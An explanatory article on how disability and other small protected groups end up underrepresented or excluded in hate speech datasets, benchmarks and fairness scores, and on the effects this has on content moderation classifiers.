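# Leaving small protected groups out of hate speech training data: what it does to the fairness of content moderation

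## Hate speech classifiers and the groups they are meant to protect

Hate speech is language that attacks people because they belong, or appear to belong, to a group defined by a characteristic such as race, religion or disability. Most large social media platforms forbid it. Their users post far more than human moderators can read, so the platforms rely on classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a post is to be hateful. These classifiers learn from posts that people have already labelled.

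Hate speech differs from other abuse in its link to a group. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) regard the message "They should lock you up!" as problematic but not as hate speech, even if its target belongs to a minority. Adding a slur for that minority makes it hate speech, because the slur ties the threat to the group.

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic that a law or a platform's policy shields from hate speech. The target of a hateful post is the group it attacks, and a category is a dataset's label for one kind of target, such as "disability". Some categories, mainly disability, have too few labelled posts to train a classifier or to measure its performance with any confidence. Dataset builders have often responded by removing disability from the labels, the training data or the evaluation. The effect of this exclusion depends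 on how people build and test the classifier.

### From posts to decisions

To build a hate speech classifier, developers collect posts, and annotators then label each one, ideally following written guidelines that reflect the platform's policy. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of a moderation model, a traditional classifier needs thousands of these examples, both safe and unsafe, picked by hand.

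Training comes next. For each post the model produces a score p between 0 and 1, and the label y is 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless. A standard measure of the error on that post is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is small when the score agrees with the label and grows very large when the model is confidently wrong. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, over many passes, to bring down the average loss. In the plain version of this procedure every post has the same weight. If 50 of 10,000 training posts attack disabled people, they supply half a percent of the terms in the average, and a model can reach a low average while scoring most of those 50 badly.

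Somebody must then choose a threshold, the score above which the platform acts. A platform might automatically delete posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, uses one model to predict whether a post is hate speech and a separate system to determine whether to delete it, demote it or pass it to human reviewers, according to its *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta orders the reviewers' queue by severity, how fast people are sharing the post and how likely it is to break the rules. A hateful post with a low score may therefore wait a long time for human review or never receive it.

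Meta also uses the reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers. YouTube does the same, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. People check what its automated systems flag, and their decisions are used to retrain those systems. This helps less when the classifier tends to miss attacks on a particular group, because posts that neither software nor users flag produce no decisions to train on.

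Some newer systems, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are language models that read a written policy each time they make a decision. OpenAI reported in 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company runs small, fast classifiers first and has a slower reasoning model examine only what they flag, so content the classifiers miss never reaches the reasoning model.

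### Three ways to label a post

The sentence "Disabled people should not be allowed to vote" calls for political exclusion, which Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy forbids. What a classifier can learn from this sentence depends on the labels available to the annotator.

The simplest design has two labels, hateful and not hateful. If a post attacks disabled people, the annotator labels it hateful, and it contributes to training even if the dataset has only a handful like it. But the labels don't record who was attacked, so someone has to go back and label the targets to count how many hateful posts attacked disabled people, or how many of those the classifier missed.

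Other datasets have one class per target. Talat and Hovy's 2016 dataset, which Khurana and colleagues cite as a deliberately narrow one, has classes for racism, sexism and neither. The sentence about voting is not racist or sexist, so an annotator who follows the scheme has to label it "neither", and the classifier then treats an attack on disabled people as an example of harmless speech. The builder could instead discard the post, which would avoid training the classifier on a false label. Posts that attack disabled women, for example, cause a further difficulty, because one class cannot record two targets.

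A third design has annotators label both whether a post is hateful and whom it attacks, as in HateXplain, a dataset from 2021. Developers can train a classifier on the first label alone, so that a rare target does not need its own class, and use the second to report results for each group instead of one average (disaggregated evaluation). Annotation takes longer with this design. If annotators record groups only for hateful posts, developers also cannot measure how often the classifier flags harmless talk about disability, because they do not know which harmless posts mention it.

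With any of these designs, the guidelines may not define who counts as a target. Khurana and colleagues point to a 2017 dataset by Davidson and colleagues that does not define potential targets, and they warn that people who use a dataset may expect it to cover things its annotations do not. They advise specifying the target groups first, and doing so for the task at hand. A platform that wants to keep its users safe, for example, may need a broader definition than a system that helps enforce criminal law.

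### Whom the rules protect

Platform policies and laws do differ in this way, and disability is one of the places where they part.

Meta lists disability and serious disease as separate protected characteristics. It protects age only in combination with another characteristic. The company loosened its rules in January 2025, but The Intercept (2025) found that disability was still on the public list afterwards. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* also lists disability. YouTube says it bases its list on existing laws and on advice from experts in civil rights and hate speech.

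European criminal law lists fewer protected groups. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008), which remains in force, obliges member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Neither the offence nor the preamble's definition of "hatred" includes disability. The preamble allows states to extend some of the offences to groups defined by other criteria, such as social status or political convictions, so the protection of disabled people from incitement varies with national law. Khurana and colleagues note that national laws also differ on language, which is a basis for a protected group in Belgian law but not in Dutch law.

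Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, summarised in spunout's *Discrimination and Xenophobia in the EU*, prohibits discrimination on many grounds, including disability. But a ban on discrimination does not by itself create a duty to punish hateful speech.

| Rule | What it governs | Characteristics named | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, hateful conduct policy | Posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Disability; serious disease; race; ethnicity; caste; national origin; religious affiliation; sex; gender identity; sexual orientation | Yes |
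| YouTube, hate speech policy | Videos, comments and live streams | Disability; age; religion; race, ethnicity or caste; nationality; immigration status; sexual orientation; sex or gender; being a veteran; being a victim of a major violent event, or a victim's relative | Yes |
| Council of the European Union, Framework Decision | Crimes that every member state must punish | Race; colour; descent; religion; national or ethnic origin | No |
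| EU Charter, Article 21, as summarised by spunout | Discrimination | Disability; age; race; religion or belief; sexual orientation; and others | Yes |

Platforms' lists of protected groups change. Tubefilter's *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules has trans rights* (2025) reported that YouTube had quietly deleted "gender identity and expression" from its policy. Google's transparency pages describe a version of the policy that includes gender identity. Both versions include disability.

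EU law may also change. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), dated 4 November, proposes to withdraw legislative initiatives that lack support in Parliament and Council. These include the plan to make hate an EU-level crime, according to *EU planerar direktiv mot näthat* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish blog critical of such laws. The Commission is instead considering a directive on online incitement to violence and hatred. In early November, the directive's legal basis and content were still unclear, including whether it would name disability.

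The choice of list can affect how well a moderation system scores. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) grades the explanations that language models give for their verdicts, using four equally weighted components. One component is 1 if the explanation names a group on a chosen list and 0 if it does not. Another, a consistency check, can be 1 for a hateful verdict only if the first is 1. The default list comes from the United Nations and includes disability, but users can select a platform's list or supply their own. If they supply the Framework Decision's list, which omits disability, an explanation that correctly identifies an attack on disabled people and names no other group scores 0 on both components, and so loses up to half of the maximum score.

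A platform's policy may therefore cover a group that its classifier was never trained to protect. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier is never given the policy. It infers the rules from what posts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from safe ones. Listing "disability" in the policy guides annotators and reviewers, but it affects the classifier only through correctly labelled posts about disabled people. If the builders left those posts out, the classifier can rely only on what carries over from attacks on other groups and on what its underlying language model already encodes. The published policy reads the same in either case, so a disabled user cannot tell from it whether the classifier was trained on such posts.

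### Counting the errors

To find out whether a classifier keeps the promise, an evaluator runs it on labelled posts that played no part in training and compares its verdicts with the labels. Here is an invented test of 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful post | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless post | 45 | 855 |

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, and flags 125, of which 80 are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful (80 of 125, or 64%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags (45 of 900, or 5%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is about 0.71 in this example. Because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller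 of the two numbers, flagging every post cannot produce a high F1.

Precision and the false positive rate both concern wrongful flags, and people easily confuse them. Precision depends heavily on how common hate is in the test, and the same classifier's precision falls as hate becomes rarer. If a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate is given 10,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful, it catches 80 attacks and wrongly flags 495 harmless posts, so its precision is only about 14%. Test sets often contain a far larger share of hate than a platform does, so benchmark results can overstate a classifier's precision in actual use. Precision is also a poor way to compare two groups if one attracts more hate in the test data than the other.

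None of these figures measures how well the classifier protects a small group. If four of the 100 hateful posts in the table attack disabled people and the classifier misses all four, overall recall is still 80%.

### What equal protection can mean

"Protecting all groups equally" can mean at least two things. One is equal recall, where an attack on disabled people is as likely to be caught as an attack on Muslims. Another is equal false positive rates, where a harmless post mentioning disability is no more likely to be flagged than a harmless post mentioning Islam. Machine learning fairness researchers call the first "equal opportunity" and the two together "equalized odds".

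A missed attack hurts the people it targets, while a wrongful flag silences the author of a harmless post. When the post is about disability, that author may well be a disabled person describing an ordinary day. Hu and Lee identify both continued harm and the suppression of legitimate expression as consequences of these errors.

One equality can hold while the other fails, and a single classifier is enough to show it. Imagine a test with 100 attacks on religious groups, 100 attacks on disabled people, and 1,000 harmless posts mentioning each. The platform first applies one threshold to everything, then lowers it for posts that mention disability:

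| | Recall, religion | Recall, disability | False positive rate, religion | False positive rate, disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all posts | 80% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Lower threshold for posts on disability | 80% | 80% | 5% | 20% |

With a single threshold, harmless posts about either subject are equally likely to be flagged, but the classifier misses 60 of the 100 attacks on disabled people. An evaluator who looked only at false positive rates would pass this arrangement. Using a lower threshold for posts about disability equalizes recall, which would satisfy an evaluator who looked only at that measure, but the classifier then flags 280 posts about disability, 200 of them harmless.

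Equal recall and equal false positive rates across groups are a weak guarantee on their own, because a classifier that never flags anything has 0% for both in every group. The rates themselves matter as well as the gaps between groups. How much a wrongful flag matters also depends on what happens to the post afterward. A platform might reasonably accept more wrongful flags in exchange for higher recall if a reviewer restores the posts within minutes, but probably not if deletion is automatic.

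Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. In the example, attacks on disabled people and ordinary talk about disability get overlapping scores, so no threshold can separate them. Separating them usually takes labelled examples of both.

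## How a group comes to have few examples

A group usually has few examples long before anyone proposes to drop its category. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, splits building a dataset into seven steps, from defining hate to combining the annotators' labels. A dataset can lose examples of hate against disabled people at most of these steps, and the losses multiply. If a search retrieves half of the attacks on a group and annotators recognise half of those, only a quarter enter the data as hate.

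### What existing datasets cover

Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, screened 2,533 papers and kept 341, which introduced 492 datasets up to March 2022. Race is a target in 38% of the datasets, gender in 35%, religion in 32%, sexuality in 22% and political affiliation in 19%. Class, disability and age are rare. Another 36% of the datasets name no target.

English accounts for 61% of the datasets. In other languages the most common target changes (religion in Arabic and Turkish, gender in Spanish and French), but disability stays rare. A few datasets do label it, including a multilingual one (Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2019) that has a "special needs" target. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators wrote in the target of hateful tweets in eight languages. "Disability" was among the answers, but so rare that the published breakdown puts it under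 "Other", along with caste, age, occupation and social class.

Yu's percentages are shares of datasets, and a dataset can name a group but contain very few posts about it. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HateXplain, which records the groups that posts target, the three most frequent groups account for 44.4% of the labelled posts and the ten least frequent together account for 2.7%.

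*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), a newer survey, covers 135 datasets in 36 languages. It does not repeat the count of targets, but it records how the datasets' builders collected and labelled posts, which helps explain why some groups have few examples.

### The definition

Yu and colleagues distinguish three ways a dataset can include a target. A conceptualized target appears in the builders' definition of hate. An operationalized target appears in how they made the data, for instance as a search term or a label. A detected target appears in the collected posts, whether or not the builders planned for it.

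The groups that a dataset names in its definition of hate speech often differ from the groups it labels as targets. In a closer look at 15 widely cited English datasets, Yu and colleagues found only 3 that labelled exactly the targets in their definitions. Seven named targets but did not label them, two labelled targets that their definitions lacked, and three neither named nor labelled any. The 15 were a convenience sample, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. In the seven, the annotators' instructions often mentioned the groups, but annotators were asked only to mark each post as hateful or not. Yu and colleagues suspect that cost was the reason.

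Researchers searched the hateful posts in each dataset for words associated with each group to identify which groups were targeted. Groups that the builders included in their definition of hate speech but did not account for when building the dataset often had few examples or none. For example, the definition for Founta and colleagues' 2018 dataset includes disability, but only 1% of the hateful posts contained words associated with it.

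Other definitions never mention disability. Of the 18 English datasets whose targets Khurana and colleagues list, seven name neither disability nor health. Two of the seven leave their list of targets open with phrases such as "other identity factor". Another follows EU law, which omits disability. Wang and colleagues found no definition of hate for 23 of their 135 datasets.

Dataset builders can catch this problem before collecting anything by checking whether disability appears in the definition of hate speech, the search terms and the label set. If it appears only in the definition, the finished dataset will probably contain few examples of hate speech against disabled people.

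### The platform and the moment

In Wang and colleagues' survey of 135 datasets, 70 include posts from Twitter, 11 from YouTube and 2 from Instagram. The datasets therefore contain much less of the abuse people leave under videos and photographs.

Many builders narrow the source further. Twenty-five of the datasets collect posts by particular authors. One of these contains tweets from 15 American political figures, and its creators found six main themes in the hateful and abusive ones: Islam, women, race and ethnicity, immigration, terrorism and American politics. Another 26 datasets collect comments on pages or accounts the builder chose. If none of those belong to disabled people, the dataset leaves out the comments disabled people receive there.

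The date when posts are collected also affects which groups appear in a dataset. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) relabelled part of a 2019 Twitter dataset in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*. Many of the tweets they quote are about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, gun control or party politics. Yu searched that dataset's offensive posts by word and found political targets in 29% of them and targets relating to disability in almost none. Random sampling does not remove this effect. HateDay randomly samples a single day in September 2022, when political hate made up 66% of all hate in German and religious hate made up 41% in India.

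Counting the posts that target each group by source and by month of collection would show whether a group's examples are less varied than their total suggests. This would be the case if, for example, nearly all the disability posts came from one forum or one week.

### Keywords

Dataset builders rarely sample posts at random, because very few posts are hateful. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 540,000 representative tweets and estimated that 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's policy. If one in a hundred hateful tweets attacked disabled people, a builder would have to read about 3.4 million random tweets to collect 100 such attacks. With three annotators per tweet, that would take over 10 million labels. The study produced 1.6 million labels, and it is the largest manual annotation effort in hate speech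 research to date.

So builders search for words instead, as they did for 73 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey, and the examples they find depend on the words they choose.

In an early example, *Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media* (2016), Silva, Mondal and colleagues searched 512 million English tweets and 27.55 million posts from Whisper, an anonymous app, for sentences of the form "I hate X", or variants such as "I can't stand X". X had to be a single word followed by "people", or one of 116 highly offensive words from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate terms. They then sorted the most common targets into categories by hand. Their two examples for disability are "retard" and "bipolar people".

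Hate against disabled people made up 0.19% of the hateful tweets and 0.41% of the hateful Whisper posts, or roughly 39 and 31 posts. The method was precise. The researchers checked 100 posts from each platform by hand, and all of them expressed hate against somebody. But Silva and colleagues did not design the method to find most hate speech. It would miss "I hate people with autism", because the word order does not match what the method looks for, and any attack in which the writer does not state their feelings.

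*Peer to Peer Hate* (ElSherief, Nilizadeh and colleagues, 2018) used the same word list two years later, with very different results. The researchers kept only 2 of Hatebase's 7 English disability terms. They searched a 1% sample of Twitter and kept tweets that scored high for toxicity, mentioned another account and contained a word such as "you". Of the 25,278 accounts that posted hate, 8,044 (32%) used those two disability terms.

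Yu and colleagues extended ElSherief's list into their own dictionary and used it to find disability in 9% of the hateful posts across the 15 datasets.

| Posts | How the researchers identified disability | Disability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Silva and colleagues | "I hate X" sentences | 0.19% of hateful posts |
| Whisper, same study | "I hate X" sentences | 0.41% of hateful posts |
| Twitter, ElSherief and colleagues | Two Hatebase terms, in tweets addressed to someone | 32% of accounts posting hate |
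| The same Twitter dataset, Yu and colleagues | Dictionary of 17 words | 24% of hateful posts |
| A 2019 Reddit dataset, Yu and colleagues | Dictionary of 17 words | 27% of hateful posts |
| All 15 datasets, Yu and colleagues | Dictionary of 17 words | 9% of hateful posts |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since one counts accounts and the others count posts. Still, the range from a fifth of a percent to almost a third reflects differences in the searches more than differences in how often people attack disabled people.

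There is good reason to doubt the 9% figure. Yu and colleagues checked their dictionary on 33 posts, three for each of 11 categories, and it identified the right target in 21. They report this as an average precision of 68%, although 21 of 33 is 64%. Three posts are far too few to estimate precision for disability alone. They did not measure recall, so the share of attacks the dictionary misses is unknown.

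The word list probably counts some examples that don't target disabled people and misses some that do. All 17 disability entries are insults, mostly forms of "retard", "tard", "cripple" and "gimp". People often use these words against opponents who are not disabled. One entry, "libtard", is an insult for liberals, and Parent and colleagues' guidelines code it that way. The gender list includes "women" and "girls", but the disability list has no neutral term such as "disabled", "deaf" or "wheelchair", so the sentence "Disabled people should not be allowed to vote" would not count.

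Calling someone a "retard" harms disabled people. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) sorts the hate that 50 disabled content creators encountered into 11 types, one of which is using disability as an insult. ElSherief and colleagues' annotators judged 97.8% of a sample of the study's tweets to be hate speech and 94.3% to be attacks on the account mentioned, which leaves open whether that person was disabled. A classifier trained on such posts gets many examples of one kind of ableism and few of the rest.

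A list of slurs may miss most of the hate speech against a group. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) reports finding no public dataset of ableist speech, so it uses 175 ableist comments collected largely from posts in which disabled people had called them out. Of these, 113 (65%) were implicit, with no slur, threat or eugenic claim, so a list of slurs would find few of them. The 65% is not a platform-wide rate, because people may be more inclined to discuss a subtle remark than an obvious one.

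A quick test is to count the disability posts that contain none of the search terms. Reading fifty posts that do contain one, and noting whom each attacks, would show how many are general insults.

### The annotation form

Even when the search finds a post, annotators may not record which group it targets. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 34 datasets record only whether a post is hateful or abusive. Another 54 use a hierarchy of questions, and 43 of those start with a similar yes-or-no question. If the answer is no, the annotator never reaches the question about the target.

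Annotation guidelines can lead annotators to mark ableist hate as not identity abuse. Parent and colleagues tell annotators that abuse of a single member of a group is not identity abuse. This suits their purpose of studying hate against groups, but much ableist hate targets individuals. The taxonomy in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* includes questioning someone's ability, denying them access, and mocking or invalidating their disability. People with invisible disabilities reported more invalidation. A comment such as "You walked fine yesterday, give the chair to someone who needs it" names no group and contains no slur.

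Hateful language can also be hard to recognize without the post above it. *AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset of anti-autistic language, gives annotators the surrounding sentences and lets them answer "Needs More Context". *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) had annotators judge a story sentence by sentence and then as a whole, to capture ableism in the narrative as well as in the wording. Annotators who saw only one sentence and had only two answers to choose from would label many such cases "not hateful".

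Free-text target fields, as in HateDay, avoid forcing a post into the wrong category, but they split a group such as disabled people into tiny labels ("autistic people", "the deaf", "mentally ill") unless someone groups them. Rereading every post with the target "other" or a blank target is tedious, but it is the surest way to find posts about disability that were not labelled as such.

### The vote

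Several annotators usually label each post, and the builder then reduces their answers to one. Simple majority is the rule in 48 of Wang and colleagues' datasets. This works well when most annotators can recognise the attack. If each of three annotators independently recognises it with probability p, the chance that at least two do so is

3p² − 2p³

Suppose each annotator labels a post hateful with probability p. For a blatant slur with p = 0.9, the majority labels the post hateful 97% of the time. For a subtler remark with p = 0.4, it does so only 35% of the time, less often than a single annotator would. Nine datasets discard posts on which annotators disagree, which leaves even fewer hateful examples. At p = 0.4, this rule discards 72% of posts, keeps 22% as harmless and keeps 6% as hateful.

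It is harder to establish whether p is lower for ableism. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) argues that social bias against disabled people can influence how annotators label posts about them. Bhandari cites a 2021 study of cyberbullying in which outside annotators were less likely to notice implicit references to bullying than the people who had posted about being bullied. This suggests that p may be lower for ableism too, but the study did not concern disability. Most datasets could not answer the question, since 78 of the 135 report nothing about who their annotators were, and Wang and colleagues do not include disability among the attributes they count for the others.

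*AUTALIC* shows some of what aggregation removes. Its annotators chose "ableist" 1,023 times, but only 242 of about 2,400 sentences ended up with that label. With three annotators per sentence, those 242 sentences account for at most 726 of the choices. So at least 297 times, an annotator chose "ableist" for a sentence that did not get that label in the final data. Some of those annotators may have been wrong, but there is no way to check from the single label.

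A second majority vote, on which group a post targets, could lose more examples. This happened with a different follow-up question in Parent and colleagues' data. The majority of five annotators marked 395 tweets as identity abuse, but only 375 of those have a majority answer on whether the tweet names the group openly. The other 20 became "not applicable", presumably because annotators who saw no identity abuse had left the question blank.

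High overall agreement among annotators can hide disagreement about hateful posts. HateDay's three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but fewer than 2% of the tweets were hateful, so the figure mostly reflects agreement about harmless ones. Dataset builders who keep the individual labels can take the posts that at least one annotator called hateful and calculate, for each target group, the share that the vote overruled. A much higher share for disability than for race would suggest that the annotators or the guidelines are contributing to the shortage of disability examples.

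### Rare, or never collected

A dataset may have few disability posts because attacks on disabled people are rare on the platform, or because they are common but the builder's method misses them.

HateDay is the best evidence that attacks on some groups are rare, because it sampled tweets without using keywords and disability still ended up in "Other". But the evidence is thin, because each sample of 20,000 tweets contained only between 31 hateful tweets (Kenya) and 430 (India). If 2% of hateful tweets attacked disabled people, a sample with 31 hateful tweets would more likely than not contain no such attack. HateDay also counts a tweet as hateful only if two of three annotators recognised the hate without seeing the rest of the thread.

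The accounts of disabled creators and the many implicit comments in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* suggest that attacks are being missed, though neither source gives a rate. Researchers can overlook even common kinds of hate. For example, Tonneau and colleagues found that political hate was more prevalent on Twitter than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries they studied.

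Both explanations can be true at once. Attacks on disabled people could make up a tiny share of all tweets but a large share of the replies that a disabled person receives. A dataset builder can check by randomly sampling those replies and including disabled people among the annotators. If attacks are common in the sample, better collection can supply the missing examples. If they are rare, more searching will find few, and the builder will have to write or generate examples or accept a small category.

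## Datasets and benchmarks that left small categories out, and the reasons given

When dataset builders find only a few posts about disability, they often drop them when combining datasets, fold them into a larger category such as "other", or leave disability off the list of labels. Some train on the posts but leave disability out of the fairness score.

A classifier can learn from posts filed under "other", though not from posts that the builder dropped, but nobody can tell how well it handles attacks on disabled people in particular. Leaving disability out of the fairness score also keeps developers from seeing how well a model handles these attacks, so those who choose between models on that score have no reason to prefer one that protects disabled people.

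### Dropped when datasets are combined

In *Multiclass hate speech detection with an aggregated dataset*, Walsh and Greaney (2025) combined four existing datasets to build a classifier that identifies the kind of hate in a tweet. They sorted the tweets into ethnicity, gender, religion, sexuality and non-hate. The combined dataset has no disability class, although their introduction proposes a definition of hate speech that includes disability, and annotators had labelled disability in their largest source, the Berkeley Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

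| Source | Ethnicity | Gender | Religion | Sexuality | Non-hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talat, 2016 | 0 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 891 |
| Berkeley corpus | 1,271 | 1,441 | 715 | 927 | 1,089 |
| HateXplain | 339 | 14 | 89 | 101 | 136 |
| Toraman and colleagues, 2022 | 405 | 0 | 328 | 0 | 366 |
| Total in the paper | 2,015 | 2,347 | 1,132 | 1,028 | 2,482 |

(The paper prints 1,493 for ethnicity in the Berkeley corpus, but only 1,271 fits its totals. Its gender column adds up to one less than the total.)

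Walsh and Greaney filtered each source differently. From the Berkeley corpus, they took only the tweets, leaving out Reddit and YouTube comments, and counted a tweet as hateful if its hate score was at least 0.5. From HateXplain, they removed tweets aimed at protected characteristics that their study did not cover. From Toraman's dataset, they removed sport and politics, which are not protected characteristics, and gender, because that label also covered sexuality. They also dropped 93 racist tweets from Talat's dataset because the hate was mostly in the hashtags, which they planned to strip out during cleaning. In each source, they reduced the number of non-hate tweets to roughly the average size of the hate classes.

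Walsh and Greaney also removed Berkeley tweets that attacked more than one characteristic. This rule would have excluded many attacks on disabled women even if disability had been a class. They relaxed it for sexuality, they say, to get more tweets in that class. They kept tweets labelled with both sexuality and gender, and classed them as sexuality, if they contained a hateful insult about sexuality. Later they deleted duplicates from the larger classes but left them in the religion and sexuality training data to give those classes more weight. The paper describes no similar effort for disability.

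The reasons Walsh and Greaney give for leaving out disability are that few datasets label several protected characteristics, that those datasets define hate differently, and that covering more groups would require a new and much larger corpus, which was outside the scope of their study. They do not say that disability had too few tweets. They give no count of disability tweets and set no minimum size for a class, and they kept the 14 gender tweets that HateXplain supplied.

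These reasons explain the absence of caste better than the absence of disability, which the Berkeley annotators had already labelled. Walsh and Greaney themselves describe a 2022 study by Sachdeva and colleagues that trained models on the Berkeley corpus to identify eight kinds of target, including disability. The best model's F1 ranged from 0.3 to 0.85 across categories, with lower scores for the rarer ones. Sachdeva and colleagues did not examine whether the posts were hateful, but their results show that the labels were usable.

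Walsh and Greaney could have made the better argument that a classifier may learn a source's quirks when a class is drawn only from that source. But 90% of their sexuality tweets also came from the Berkeley corpus.

Walsh and Greaney note that the narrower range of categories in other studies may reduce confusion between classes, but may also prevent models from detecting kinds of hate for which there is less data. This applies to their own dataset too, which also leaves out some characteristics. They call the missing characteristics essential for protecting everyone from online hate, and they name disability among those that future work should add.

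Sexuality, the smallest hate class, had the lowest error rate (12%) when they tested an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The rate for non-hate, the largest class, was 41%. These results don't support the idea that the smallest class must perform worst, but the sexuality figure rests on few tweets. If the 939 test tweets had the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, about 107 were about sexuality, and the LSTM misclassified about 13 of them. The relaxed rule also let in tweets with an explicit insult, which are probably easier to recognise.

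A class of a thousand tweets is not very small. When Walsh and Greaney trained another model, GPT-2, on a fifth of the data, which would include about 200 sexuality tweets, its overall F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.34, and it classified many hateful tweets as non-hate.

*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) combined datasets and started with 44 categories, one of which ("economic") had four tweets. The researchers grouped related categories and ignored any class with less than 1% of the hateful tweets. Disability remained as one of seven classes, alongside racism, sexism, sexual orientation, religion, "other" and not-hate.

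### Filed under "other"

*Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (Abusager, 2026) uses 39,747 tweets in five classes of similar size. One class, "Other Hate", has 7,823 tweets and includes attacks based on physical disability, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

Recall for a catch-all class such as "Other Hate", like overall recall, barely drops when a classifier fails completely on a small group. Misclassifying 100 attacks on disabled people would lower the class's recall by only 1.3 percentage points. A moderator also cannot tell from the label "Other Hate" whom the post attacked.

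Dataset builders sometimes use earlier research to decide which groups get their own label. *THOS* (2023), a dataset of 8,282 tweets, started with ethnicity, origin, race and religion because previous studies had found these to be the most common targets. Political groups and individuals were added after a pilot, and everything else went into "other". Relying on earlier research can leave a group without a label for a long time. If early datasets miss most attacks on disabled people, such attacks look uncommon, so the next builder gives disability no label and the next survey of datasets finds few examples.

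One of those early studies may have missed some of the hate against disabled people. Silva and colleagues sorted only the 178 most popular hate targets into categories, because sorting by hand takes a lot of work. These targets covered 97% of their data. The unsorted 3% is about sixteen times as large as the 0.19% of hateful tweets that they assigned to disability. A list of popular targets leaves out rare phrasings, so some of that 3% may have attacked disabled people, but nobody knows how much.

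### Missing from the label list

Toraman and colleagues' dataset, one of the four that Walsh and Greaney combined, sorts tweets by religion, gender, race, politics and sport. The sport category can include football fans as a target, but the dataset has no label for disabled people.

For *HateXplain* (2020), Mathew, Saha and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and had three annotators label each one. The paper lists the targets annotators could choose: five races or ethnicities, five religions, men, women, heterosexual and gay people, indigenous people, and refugees or immigrants, plus "none" and "others". Disability is not on the list. In a footnote, the team explains that it removed other sexual and gender orientations because of "low incidence", but does not mention disability.

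Yet the raw annotations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, include the label "Disability". So at least some annotators could choose it, and two of Walsh and Greaney's four sources had disability labels of some kind.

For two of the published HateXplain posts, two of the three annotators chose "Disability", which would be enough for a majority. One is a tweet that strings slurs together, including "retard", to see whether the author gets banned. The other is a Gab post that insults women and a Muslim in public office and does not mention disability. Anyone who wants to recover a disability category from the dataset would therefore have to reread the posts as well as count the labels.

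Later researchers who rely on the published HateXplain paper adopt its list of categories. *DefVerify* (2024), which examines whether hate speech models reflect the definitions behind their datasets, summarises HateXplain's definition as covering race, religion, gender and sexual orientation. On that reading, a model that misses attacks on disabled people is still consistent with its dataset's definition.

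*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) argues that a definition of hate speech should not limit which groups can be targets, because such limits vary between cultures and new targets emerge. An open definition covers unlisted groups but does not supply labels for them.

### In the training data but not in the score

In 2019 Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, ran a competition on Kaggle, a machine learning contest site. Entrants had to detect toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to make someone leave a discussion, without treating the mere mention of a group as toxic. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, but the competition shaped how researchers measure bias in detecting both.

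Jigsaw supplied nearly two million comments, and annotators had labeled about 450,000 of them for the identities mentioned. Four of the 24 identity labels were for disability: physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, and other.

According to slides from Data Council, which runs data conferences, more than 3,000 teams took part in the competition and the score covered "all identities". But under the competition's rules, only identities with more than 500 examples in the test set counted. Psychiatric or mental illness met this threshold, and the other three disability labels did not. A team could therefore win with a model that flagged every harmless comment about wheelchair users, as long as this barely affected its overall accuracy.

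The scoring formula makes this exclusion matter more than it would in an ordinary average. For each of three bias measures, Jigsaw combined the results for N identities as

M = [(m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + m_Nᵖ) / N]^(1/p), with p = −5

where m is the result for one identity. The negative power gives the worst results extra weight. Suppose nine groups score 0.90 and a tenth scores 0.60. The ordinary average is 0.87, but Jigsaw's formula gives 0.81. If the tenth group falls below the threshold, the result is 0.90. The formula exists to penalise a model for failing one group, and the threshold removes that penalty for the smallest groups.

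Other researchers later reused the comments and scored even fewer groups. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on data that differs from their training data, includes a version of Jigsaw's dataset. It scores eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The team omitted psychiatric or mental illness, the only disability label counted in the competition, citing a "lack of sufficient data for accurate estimation".

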